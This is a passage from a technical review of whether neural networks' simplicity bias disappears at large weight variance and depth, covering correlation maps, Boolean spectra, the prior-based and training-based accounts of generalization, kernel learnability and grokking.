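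The 32-layer network has a weight variance of 4, which gives a $q^*$ of about 2.51 and a $\chi_1$ of about 1.53. The slope at zero is 0.846, so $\xi_c$ is about six layers, and reducing a small correlation a hundredfold takes about 27 layers. Even with infinite weight variance, the same reduction would take about ten layers.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked only when the depth was not much larger than $\xi_c$. They also showed that in the chaotic regime, gradients grow exponentially as they travel back through the layers. A flat erf spectrum requires a depth of several times $\xi_c$, so the networks with the flattest priors are likely to be hard to train, which complicates experiments on trained networks.

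### Three bits by hand

The three-bit case can be worked out completely. As the weight variance of an erf network without biases goes to infinity, almost every neuron receives a very large positive or negative number, so erf returns nearly $+1$ or $-1$, and each hidden layer maps the correlation $c$ to $(2/\pi)\arcsin c$.

Two three-bit inputs that differ in one bit have overlap $1/3$, and those that differ in two bits have overlap $-1/3$. Let $a$ be the correlation between the network's outputs on inputs that differ in one bit. Because the map is odd, the correlation is $-a$ for inputs that differ in two bits and $-1$ for opposite inputs. With the total variance scaled to one, the eigenvalue formula gives

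$$\mu_1 = \frac{1 + a}{4}, \qquad \mu_3 = \frac{1 - 3a}{4}, \qquad \mu_0 = \mu_2 = 0 .$$

Without a hidden layer, $a = 1/3$ and the degree-3 eigenvalue is zero, because the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs. One hidden layer gives $a = (2/\pi)\arcsin(1/3) \approx 0.216$, and each further layer applies the same map.

The last two columns of the table give the prior probabilities of the function that copies the first bit and the parity of all three, which are two of the 16 odd functions on three bits.

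| Hidden layers | $a$ | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_3$ | $P$(first bit) | $P$(parity of all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 10.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.285 | 0.146 | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.251 | 0.247 | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| limit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25% | 6.25% |

After one hidden layer with unlimited weight variance, the network is still about five times as likely to copy the first bit as to compute the parity. Large weights alone do not remove this bias, because the eigenvalues of these two functions converge only as depth increases. For seven-bit inputs, two inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of $5/7$, and it takes ten hidden layers to bring that correlation below 0.01.

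Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, proved a related result without assuming infinitely wide layers. They studied networks with $n$ input bits, layers of width $n$, no biases, and the sign function as the activation, which erf approaches as the weight variance grows without limit. If the depth stays bounded as $n$ grows, flipping a small fraction of the input bits rarely changes the output. If the depth grows without limit, however slowly, then with high probability the outputs before and after such a change are almost uncorrelated. The effective weight variance is the same in both cases, so this result also suggests that depth causes the difference.

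In the same limit $\chi_1$ is infinite, because the arcsine curve is vertical at 1. A single layer then separates very close inputs as strongly as possible, but the three-bit spectrum is still far from flat. The vertical slope matters more for inputs that vary continuously. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts random networks with step activations in a "fractal" class and those with ReLU activations in a more regular one. Boolean inputs are too far apart for this fine-scale roughness to have much effect.

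### Sine networks need no depth

A single erf layer can flatten the spectrum only so far because erf saturates. When the weights are large, each neuron's output is close to the sign of its input, and making the weights larger doesn't change that sign. Two correlated inputs to a neuron often have the same sign at any scale, so the outputs stay correlated. Sine doesn't saturate, so larger weights keep pushing the two inputs further apart around the cycle, until their sines are almost independent.

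The identity $\sin u \sin u' = \tfrac{1}{2}[\cos(u-u') - \cos(u+u')]$ makes this exact. The average cosine of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $v$ is $e^{-v/2}$. If $u$ and $u'$ each have variance $\sigma_w^2$ and have correlation $c$, the average product of their sines is $e^{-\sigma_w^2}\sinh(\sigma_w^2 c)$. The first hidden layer of a sine network without biases therefore maps

$$c \;\mapsto\; \frac{\sinh(\sigma_w^2 c)}{\sinh(\sigma_w^2)} \approx \pm\, e^{-\sigma_w^2(1-|c|)} .$$

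The approximation holds when $\sigma_w^2|c|$ is large, and the result has the same sign as $c$. For every $c$ other than 1 and $-1$, the result goes to zero as the weight variance grows. At a weight variance of 16, one layer reduces $5/7$ to about 0.010, nearly as small as the value after ten erf layers with unlimited variance. At 64, one layer reduces it to about $10^{-8}$.

*Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth* (2022) derives the kernel of a wide sine network with one hidden layer and biases. The kernel has a Gaussian shape, and its width depends on a frequency parameter $\omega$. Raising $\omega$ narrows the kernel, as larger first-layer weights do. Any such kernel favours low frequencies to some extent, but a sufficiently narrow one gives nearly equal weight to the few degrees that exist on seven bits.

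How narrow it has to be depends on the number of input bits. An exact formula that Yang and Salman give for exponential kernels also covers the odd degrees of the sine kernel without biases:

$$\mu_k \propto (1-\varepsilon)^k (1+\varepsilon)^{n-k}, \qquad \varepsilon = e^{-2\sigma_w^2/n} .$$

With a weight variance of 16, each odd eigenvalue is about 96 percent of the one before it on seven-bit inputs, but only about 1.5 percent on 128-bit inputs. To keep the spectrum equally flat on longer inputs, the weight variance has to grow at least in proportion to their length. Still, a shallow sine network can have a flat spectrum, and people do train sine networks, for instance to represent images.

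### Two departures from uniformity

Even in the limit of great depth and large weights, the prior may not be uniform over all Boolean functions.

With an odd activation function and no biases, the network can compute only odd functions, as in the three-bit example. Adding depth does not remove this restriction, because the correlation map sends $-1$ to $-1$, so exactly opposite inputs stay opposite at every layer. The slope of the map at $-1$ is again $\chi_1$, so in the chaotic regime the correlation between nearly opposite inputs moves away from $-1$ towards zero.

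Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, calculated that the prior of infinitely deep networks with sign activations is uniform over the odd functions. They found that appending a constant 1 to every input removes the restriction to odd functions and makes the prior uniform over all Boolean functions. For opposite seven-bit inputs, the appended bit raises the overlap from $-1$ to $-3/4$, and this overlap then decays with depth like any other. The priors are the same when all the layers share a single set of random weights.

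Biases in every layer also break the symmetry, but they cause a different departure. They restore some of the correlation that the weights remove, so it settles at a positive $c^*$ for all pairs of distinct inputs. With the total variance again scaled to one, the spectrum at great depth is

$$\mu_0 = c^* + \frac{1-c^*}{2^n}, \qquad \mu_1 = \mu_2 = \dots = \mu_n = \frac{1-c^*}{2^n} .$$

The spectrum is flat except for extra weight on the constant function. Mingard and colleagues note that, for a fixed bias variance, $c^*$ goes to zero only as the weight variance goes to infinity. This is why their proof of a uniform prior needs unlimited weight variance as well as unlimited depth.

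Even a small extra share of the variance on the constant function can greatly change the probabilities of individual functions. In an erf network with a weight variance of 64 and a bias variance of 1, $c^*$ is about 0.05, and the constant function accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance on seven-bit inputs. But this weak correlation is shared by all 128 outputs, which makes them far more likely to agree than independent outputs would be. Each of the two constant functions is roughly $10^{26}$ times as probable as under a uniform prior.

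This factor is close to the $10^{25}$ that Mingard and colleagues estimated for the simplest functions in ten-layer tanh networks with the same weight variance. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since those networks were narrow and not very deep, but it suggests that a weak remaining correlation between inputs could explain most of the simplicity bias found in them.

The remaining simplicity bias is also odd. If all pairs of outputs have the same correlation, the probability of a function depends only on how many of its outputs are 1. The prior favours functions whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Among functions with equally many ones and zeros, it gives the function that copies the first input bit the same probability as one with no pattern.

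The bias-free 32-layer erf network comes much closer to a uniform prior over the functions it can compute. Its leftover correlations are below 0.005 and have opposite signs for similar and dissimilar inputs, so they do not add up in the same way. By the same kind of calculation, the most favoured functions, which copy or negate a single bit, are only two or three times as likely as the average odd function. Yang and Salman's description of this network's prior as uniform is therefore a good approximation at infinite width.

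An activation function can act as a bias too. Suppose each neuron outputs 0 or 1 instead of $-1$ or $+1$, as a logistic function does when the weights are very large. The average output of $1/2$ is the same for every input, and the correlation map becomes $c \mapsto \tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(c)/\pi$. Its slope at 1 is infinite, so the network is chaotic, but $c^*$ is about 0.79 and the constant function dominates the spectrum at any depth. A flat spectrum therefore requires both a chaotic network and an average neuron output close to zero, since otherwise the correlations settle well above zero.

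These results all concern the conjugate kernel. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof by Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau that, in the limit of infinite depth, the neural tangent kernel also gives every pair of distinct inputs the same correlation, and that this correlation is zero under the same conditions. In that limit, a very wide network trained lazily would perform at chance on new inputs, even if training adjusted every layer.

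### Why ReLU is exempt

Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number does not change which Boolean function it computes. Changing the weight variance rescales the weights in this way, so the prior does not depend on the variance at any width or depth.

The correlation map for ReLU without biases accordingly has no $\sigma_w$ in it:

$$c \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big) .$$

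The ReLU correlation map has a slope of exactly 1 at $c = 1$. The formula for $\chi_1$ gives $\sigma_w^2/2$, which can be much larger, but the squared lengths of the representations grow by the same factor in each layer. Large weights therefore increase the distance between nearby points only by scaling all representations equally.

In random ReLU networks, correlations between outputs rise with depth instead of falling. The outputs on two opposite inputs have correlation 0 after one hidden layer, 0.32 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.60 after four. For three-bit inputs, the constant function accounts for 38 percent of the variance after one hidden layer, 55 percent after two and 65 percent after three. Mozeika and colleagues found that infinitely deep random ReLU networks compute only the two constant functions.

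Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similar classification for inputs on a sphere, where degree has a close analogue. They scaled the weights so that every layer had unit variance and sorted activation functions by the slope of the correlation map at 1. Tanh has a slope above 1, and a random tanh network becomes more irregular with depth. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1. In their numerical calculations, fewer than a handful of degrees carried at least 99 percent of a ReLU network's variance, however deep it was. As depth increases, the random ReLU network approaches a constant function but its derivatives do not vanish, which they interpret as isolated spikes on a nearly flat surface.

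Large weights do not flatten the spectrum of a ReLU network, even if it has biases. If the weights grow while the bias variance stays fixed, the biases matter less, and the prior approaches that of the network without them. This fits the observation by Mingard and colleagues that the prior of their ReLU networks barely changed with $\sigma_w$, while that of their tanh networks changed a great deal. Experimenters who want to vary the strength of the simplicity bias through the weight variance therefore have to use an activation function other than ReLU.

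## The prior-based account and what it predicts when the bias disappears

Ard Louis, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and their collaborators have developed the most detailed version of the view that generalization comes from the prior. They argue that training a network roughly amounts to sampling a function from those that fit the training data, with probability proportional to the prior. If so, the architecture and the distribution of initial weights largely determine how well a network generalizes before training begins, and a network with a uniform prior should not generalize at all.

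### From the prior to the trained network

Suppose a training set $S$ contains $m$ inputs with their labels, and training continues until the network gets all of them right. Bayes' rule then gives each function that fits $S$ the posterior probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g),$$

and gives every other function probability zero. $P(S)$ is the chance that a random network happens to fit the training set. It is the same for every $f$, so any two functions that fit the data keep the ratio they had in the prior. If one was a billion times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterwards.

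One could sample from the posterior by drawing random weights and discarding every network that gets a training label wrong. Each sample would take $1/P(S)$ draws on average, which is usually far too many, so people instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step). The account therefore also needs the assumption, stated informally by Valle Pérez and colleagues in 2018, that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) turned this into the claim that training finds each function with about its posterior probability, and tested it on standard datasets.

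Mingard and colleagues use volume to explain why a search that follows gradients should behave like random sampling. A function with a high prior probability occupies a large region of weight space, and a search from a random starting point is more likely to reach a large region than a small one. The optimizer may also favor some regions for other reasons, but these should rarely change which functions it finds most often if the volumes differ by dozens or hundreds of orders of magnitude. The argument depends on a very uneven prior, so it may not hold once the bias disappears.

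The prior-based account is meant to explain why networks with more weights than examples generalize at all. Others have found improvements of up to 5 percent with smaller batches, but the account's proponents treat such gains from tuning the optimizer as a separate question. Small optimizer effects are therefore not evidence against the account.

For a learner that does sample from the posterior, a theorem connects the prior to generalization. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, the expected error $\epsilon$ on a fresh input satisfies

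$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1} .$$

Valle Pérez and colleagues used this bound, a version of McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem, to predict the error of trained networks. With 64 examples and a target function whose prior probability is $2^{-20}$, $P(S)$ is at least $2^{-20}$, so the error is at most 29 percent with 95 percent confidence. Under a uniform prior, each new label halves the set of remaining functions, so $P(S) = 2^{-64}$ if no input repeats. The bound is then 56 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error expected from random guessing.

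The number of weights does not appear in the bound. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* explains that a biased prior serves the same purpose as a small, finite set of candidate functions in classical learning theory. *Deep lifts* (2026) reviews related proofs about randomly sampled networks that fit their training data. Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that such networks generalize when the labels are noise-free and come from a function the network can represent. Harel and colleagues extended the result to noisy labels, but only for networks with binary weights. So there is good theoretical support for the claim that sampling from a suitably biased prior is enough for generalization, but these proofs do not show that the bias is necessary for a network trained by gradient descent.

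### When every function is equally likely

Under a uniform prior, the trained network is the unbiased learner described earlier. If 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs are labelled, all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the data are equally likely, so the predictions on the 64 unseen inputs are independent coin flips.

The number of errors on the unseen inputs therefore averages 32, with a standard deviation of 4, which gives a generalization error of 50 percent, give or take about 6 points. An error of 25 percent or less would occur by luck about once in 26,000 runs. Averaging many trained networks would not help, because their predictions at every unseen input are evenly split between the two labels on average.

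More data does not help either. With 127 of the 128 labels, two functions remain, and the last output is still a coin flip.

### What a symmetry can do

The 32-layer erf network of Yang and Salman has a nearly uniform prior over the odd functions only, and here the prediction is different. Suppose the target is odd and the training set is a random half of the 128 inputs. The network knows the output at an unseen input $x$ if the training set contains $-x$, since the two outputs must be opposite. The input $-x$ is one of the other 127, of which 64 are in the training set, so this happens with probability $64/127$, or about 50 percent. Otherwise the output is a coin flip. The expected generalization error is

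$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{64}{127}\right) \approx 24.8\% .$$

With $m$ labels in place of 64, the error is $\tfrac12(1 - m/127)$, so it falls steadily as the training set grows, from 37 percent with 32 labels to 12 percent with 96. This is real generalization, but it doesn't come from a graded preference for simplicity. The expected error is the same whether the target copies the first bit or is an odd function with no other pattern. A network that relied on a simplicity bias would do much better on the target that copies the first bit.

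The slight bias left in the actual 32-layer network would hardly change this. After 64 labels, about 16 pairs of opposite inputs are still undecided, so about $2^{16}$, or 65,000, odd functions fit the data. The most favored functions in that network's prior are only two or three times as likely as the average odd function. If the target is one of them, the chance of finding it rises from about 1 in 65,000 to perhaps 1 in 20,000 or 30,000.

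The symmetry helps only if the target has it too. A random half of the inputs contains about 16 complete pairs of opposites. If the target is even, both inputs in each pair have the same label, and no odd function can fit them. If the target has no symmetry, each pair has opposite labels half the time, so an odd function can fit the whole training set in only about one case in 65,000. An experiment with such a network therefore needs an odd target, for which the baseline error is 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for a network with a uniform prior over all functions.

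### When some of the bias remains

Most networks with large weights have lost only part of their simplicity bias. Whether the remaining bias is enough for them to generalize depends on how many complex functions there are.

There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, if complexity is the length in bits of the shortest description. (For Lempel-Ziv complexity this is only approximate.) Suppose each of them has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, where $a$ measures the strength of the bias. The probability that a random network computes *some* function of complexity $K$ is then

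$$P(K) \;\propto\; 2^{K} \cdot 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K} .$$

If $a = 1$, the number of functions grows with complexity exactly as fast as the probability of each one falls, so every level of complexity is equally likely. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, complex functions are more likely in total than simple ones, even though each is individually less likely. At $a = 0.5$, the functions of complexity 120 are together $2^{50}$ times as likely as those of complexity 20. At $a = 0$, the prior is uniform, and half of all functions have the maximum complexity.

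Mingard and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and estimated $P(K)$ for their ten-layer tanh networks. $P(K)$ was nearly flat at $\sigma_w = 1$ and strongly weighted toward complex functions at $\sigma_w = 8$. They conclude that if $a$ is even slightly below 1, a network will be much less able to avoid complex functions that fit the data but generalize badly.

How much more trouble depends on the amount of data, since every label also rules out functions. Averaged over training sets of $m$ independently drawn examples, the posterior is approximately

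$$\langle P(f \mid S) \rangle \;\propto\; P(f)\,\big(1-\epsilon(f)\big)^m ,$$

where $\epsilon(f)$ is the share of all inputs that $f$ gets wrong. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 training sets, and one that is wrong on half of them about once in $2^{64}$. Training data can therefore make up for a weak prior if there is enough of it.

A rough calculation shows how much is enough. Let $N = 2^n$ be the number of possible inputs. Almost all functions have a complexity close to $N$ bits. After $m$ labels on distinct inputs, $2^{N-m}$ functions still fit, with a combined weight of about $2^{N-m} \cdot 2^{-aN}$. A target of complexity $K_t$ has weight $2^{-aK_t}$. The target outweighs all these complex functions together once

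$$m > (1-a)\,N + a K_t .$$

On seven bits with a target of complexity 20, the threshold is 31 labels at $a = 0.9$ and 74 at $a = 0.5$, so 64 labels would be enough for values of $a$ down to about 0.6. With 20 input bits there are about a million possible inputs, and the threshold rises from a few dozen labels at $a = 1$ to around 105,000 at $a = 0.9$. For any fixed $a$ below 1, the learner needs labels for at least a fraction $1-a$ of all possible inputs. The warning about slightly weaker biases is therefore too strong for the seven-bit experiments but justified for problems of realistic size.

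The same reasoning applies to the tanh networks with $\sigma_w = 8$. Their simplest functions are an estimated $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, so each has a probability of about $2^{-45}$. The complex functions that fit 64 labels have a combined probability of about $2^{-64}$. A constant target should therefore still be about 500,000 times as probable as all of them together. If probability falls at a steady exponential rate between these extremes, $a$ is about 0.7, and a target's probability drops to that combined level at a complexity of around 35. The account would then predict good generalization on the simplest targets and poor generalization on moderately simple ones.

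The assumption of a steady rate is the weakest part of this estimate. If the remaining bias comes mainly from a small correlation shared by all the outputs, it would help with a constant target but might not help at all with a target that copies an input bit.

### The same limit in kernel regression

In very wide networks one can follow the loss of bias degree by degree. Training such a network on squared error in the lazy regime amounts to kernel regression, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe how well this method learns each eigenfunction of the kernel. They define the learnability of a target $f$ as the average product of the target and the learned function $\hat f$ over all inputs, with $f$ scaled to have a mean square of one:

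$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\,\hat f(x)\big] .$$

For an eigenfunction, learnability runs from 0 with no training data to 1 when the method has learned it completely. On Boolean inputs the eigenfunctions are the parity functions. If the regression fits the labels exactly, the learnability of a parity function of degree $k$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k + \kappa}, \qquad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that} \quad \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\kappa} = m .$$

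The number $\kappa$ acts as a soft threshold that falls as the training set grows. The kernel learns parities whose eigenvalues are well above $\kappa$ and misses those whose eigenvalues are well below it.

The condition on $\kappa$ comes from a conservation law. Over any complete set of orthogonal functions, the learnabilities add up to exactly $m$, the number of training examples. For fixed training inputs, the map from the target $f$ to the learned function $\hat f$ is linear. Its outputs lie in the $m$-dimensional space spanned by the kernel's values at the training inputs, and it leaves functions in that space unchanged, so it is a projection. The learnabilities are the diagonal entries of this projection, and for any projection these add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto. The formula for $\mathcal{L}_k$ relies on an approximation, but the conservation law is exact for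 every training set in which no label follows from the others.

Each example therefore adds one unit of learnability, and the kernel determines only how that unit is divided. Simon and colleagues describe their conservation law as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible target. On seven bits, the conservation law holds for an average over only 128 targets, instead of $2^{128}$.

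The table gives the learnabilities for 64 labels on seven bits when each eigenvalue is $\rho$ times the one before it. The formula then simplifies to $\mathcal{L}_k = 1/(1+\rho^{\,3.5-k})$.

| Degree | Parity functions | Strong bias ($\rho = 0.1$) | Weak bias ($\rho = 0.5$) | Flat spectrum ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
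| 3 | 35 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With a flat spectrum, the kernel's 64 units of learnability are spread evenly over the 128 parity functions, so each function has a learnability of one half. This kernel memorizes the 64 training labels and outputs zero everywhere else. The product of target and output is therefore 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, which averages to one half.

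A learnability below one half is worse than memorization. The training inputs alone contribute one half, so the predictions on unseen inputs must be negatively correlated with the target. A strongly biased kernel makes such predictions on high-degree targets, because it uses low-degree functions that happen to fit the training labels. Its gains on simple targets are fully offset by losses on complex ones.

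The odd-function case is consistent with this account. When $x$ and $-x$ are both in the training set, the second label adds no information, so only about 48 of the 64 labels are informative. If the spectrum is flat over the odd degrees, a total learnability of about 48 is split equally among 64 parity functions, so each has a learnability of about 0.75. The learned function is right on three quarters of all inputs and undecided on the rest, which matches the earlier count.

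The conservation law also limits what a network can gain by losing its bias. When $n$ is odd, the parity of all $n$ bits has the lowest learnability of the $2^{n-1}$ odd-degree parities, because the eigenvalues never increase from one odd degree to the next. Simon and colleagues combine this with the conservation law to show that the learnability of this parity is at most $m/2^{n-1}$. Memorization gives $m/2^n$, so a fully connected network in the lazy regime can do at most twice as well on this target, whatever its depth or weight variance.

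Simon and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with the results of trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons, including on Boolean inputs. Those networks were wide enough to behave much like their kernels. The conservation law applies only when the learned function depends linearly on the labels, which is no longer true when training changes the features. A network that learns features could therefore, in principle, generalize from a flat starting spectrum without violating the law.

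### Whether a bias that can disappear explains anything

Yang and Salman found that the simplicity bias is present only in some settings. This makes it look like a side effect of particular design choices rather than the reason neural networks generalize, in which case the prior-based account would explain little.

Mingard and colleagues replied fairly defensively in 2020 that such settings are unusual in practice and do not violate the exponential bound on $P(f)$. This is correct, but it shows only that the prior-based account is compatible with the result.

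Mingard and colleagues gave a much better reply in 2025. They concede that the earlier evidence for the account had a serious weakness. Researchers could not change the bias much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the same networks produced the good generalization. In tanh networks, they can change the bias much more. If generalization on simple targets gets worse as the bias weakens, the account has passed a test that it could have failed, because it allows for networks without the bias but requires them to generalize worse.

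Another objection concerns the word "simplicity". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that classical learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalization, but that the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual models, for which there is no such theorem. In their view, the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption. *Solomonoff induction* similarly calls the prior strictly unjustified and concludes that the practical task is to understand what the prior assumes.

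This objection counts against the claim that networks succeed *because* simple functions are more likely to be true. The PAC-Bayes bound does not answer it. The bound guarantees low error when the prior gives the training labels a high probability, whether or not the functions involved are simple, but it does not establish that real data meet this condition. Proponents of the account therefore need a separate argument that real data are simple in the relevant sense, and they give one. The prediction for a uniform prior is more secure because it follows from counting functions and does not depend on any measure of simplicity.

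The prediction depends on the account's weakest assumption, that training samples from the posterior. The volume argument for that assumption works only if the volumes differ enormously. Under a uniform prior all functions occupy equal volumes, so even a slight bias in the optimizer could determine which function it finds. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the match between training and Bayesian sampling might disappear along with the simplicity bias.

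They had already seen something similar when they weakened the bias in another way, by randomizing 20 percent of the training labels in a handwritten-digit task. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3 percent of the Bayesian samples but only 24.3 percent of the trained networks. The optimizer's departures from the posterior were harmful in this case, with an average error of 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for Bayesian sampling. But the volume argument doesn't guarantee that such departures will always be harmful. If gradient descent has a simplicity bias of its own, it should be easiest to see under a uniform prior.

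## The training-based account and what it predicts

Researchers who favor the training-based account argue that gradient descent has its own bias. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, adds a bias toward small weights, and feature learning adapts the hidden layers to the target. If these effects are strong enough, a network could start with a uniform prior and still generalize.

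On both accounts, lazy training from a flat kernel memorizes the training labels and gives no useful predictions on other inputs. The training-based account can therefore explain generalization from such a kernel only if the network leaves the lazy regime.

### How initial scale changes what training finds

Very wide networks train lazily, but width is not the only cause. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output is scaled up enough and starts near zero. Training is lazy when the output reaches its targets before the gradients have changed much. For squared error, a sufficient condition is

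$$\|h(\theta_0) - y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1 ,$$

where $y^*$ is the target and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a large factor makes the left side small, as long as the initial output stays bounded. Larger initial weights do the same in a homogeneous network, meaning one whose output grows by $c^L$ when all its weights grow by a factor $c$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases is an example.

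*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) solves a model in which one can follow the whole transition. With two inputs, the model computes $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, where each coefficient is a difference of squared weights, $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. All the weights start at $\alpha$, so the initial function is zero at every scale.

Suppose there is one training example, with inputs $(2, 1)$ and target 2. Any pair with $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$ fits it. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the coefficients at every moment are

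$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(x_i s) ,$$

where $s$ grows from zero until the model fits the example. If $\alpha$ is large, a small $s$ is enough. The sinh curve is nearly straight there, so the coefficients grow in proportion to the inputs and end at $(0.8, 0.4)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large, where sinh is nearly exponential. The first coefficient then races ahead, and training ends near $(1, 0)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The result is about $(0.80, 0.39)$ for $\alpha = 1$, $(0.95, 0.10)$ for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $(0.995, 0.01)$ for $\alpha = 0.01$.

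This preference for few nonzero coefficients greatly reduces the number of examples needed when only a few of many inputs affect the target. If $r$ of $d$ inputs do, training from small weights needs on the order of $r \log d$ examples, while training from large weights needs on the order of $d$. Woodworth and colleagues also varied the relative sizes of the initial weights, which affected the solution when the overall scale was large but not in the limit of small scale. The training-based account requires a bias that does not depend on the details of the initialization, but here that bias appears at small weights, and chaotic networks start with large ones.

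The effect in real networks varies. On MNIST, Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden neurons until they fit every training image. The test error was about 1.4 percent at initial scales up to twice the standard and 2.4 percent at 50 times the standard or more. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues measured 89.7 percent test accuracy for a wide convolutional network and 61.7 percent for its linearized version, a much larger gap. But the linearized network classified only 61.0 percent of its training images correctly, so most of that gap comes from a failure to fit the data and is weak evidence about generalization.

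### Generalizing long after fitting the data

Power and colleagues (2022) reported that small networks learning arithmetic sometimes fit their training data quickly, perform near chance on new inputs for a long time, and then generalize almost perfectly. They called this grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced similar delays on other tasks by multiplying the standard initial weights by a factor $\alpha$ and using small training sets.

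| Task | Network | Training examples | $\alpha$ | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a random tanh network | tanh, two hidden layers | 100 | 2 | 0 | No generalization in 100,000 steps |
| Same | Same | 100 | 2 | 0.03 | Late generalization |
| MNIST digits | ReLU, three layers | 1,000 | 9 | 0.1 to 1 | Late, with a delay inversely proportional to weight decay |
| IMDb film reviews | LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Fit by step 100, improvement from about step 1,000 |
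| QM9 molecules | Graph convolutional network | 200 | 3 | 0 | Sharp drop in test loss around step 10,000 |

The tanh network generalized quickly at $\alpha = 0.5$, with or without weight decay. Liu and colleagues explain the delays by the size of the weights. In their picture, solutions that generalize lie near some norm $w_c$, while solutions that merely fit the data exist at every larger norm. Once the network fits the data, the gradient of the training loss nearly vanishes and weight decay $\gamma$ shrinks the norm from its initial value $w_0$ as $w_0e^{-\gamma t}$. The network therefore takes a time of about

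$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

to generalize. In support of this, holding the weight norm of a small transformer at 0.8 times its standard initial value almost eliminated the delay on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

The molecule result fits the training-based account less well, because that network improved late without weight decay. Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to implicit regularization, a bias that comes from the optimizer itself.

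### A theorem about early and late training

A homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so the norm alone cannot explain why some solutions generalize. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, make this objection and offer an explanation based on the training dynamics. They assume that

- the network is homogeneous and its output is a smooth function of the weights;
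- the initial weights are $\alpha\bar\theta$ for a fixed $\bar\theta$, and the initial output is zero;
- training follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps and weight decay $\lambda$, which shrinks as a power of $\alpha$;
- the initial neural tangent kernel can separate the training labels (or, for regression, the gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent).

The behavior then changes around the time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, in the limit of large $\alpha$. At any fixed fraction of this time, the network classifies inputs exactly as its initial tangent kernel would. Slightly after it, the direction of the weights approaches a candidate solution of

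$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i .$$

Weight decay shrinks the weights to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$ while barely changing their direction. As long as the weights are large, a tiny change of direction can fit the labels. At time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, the weights are of order one, and fitting the labels requires a much larger change of direction, which ends lazy training.

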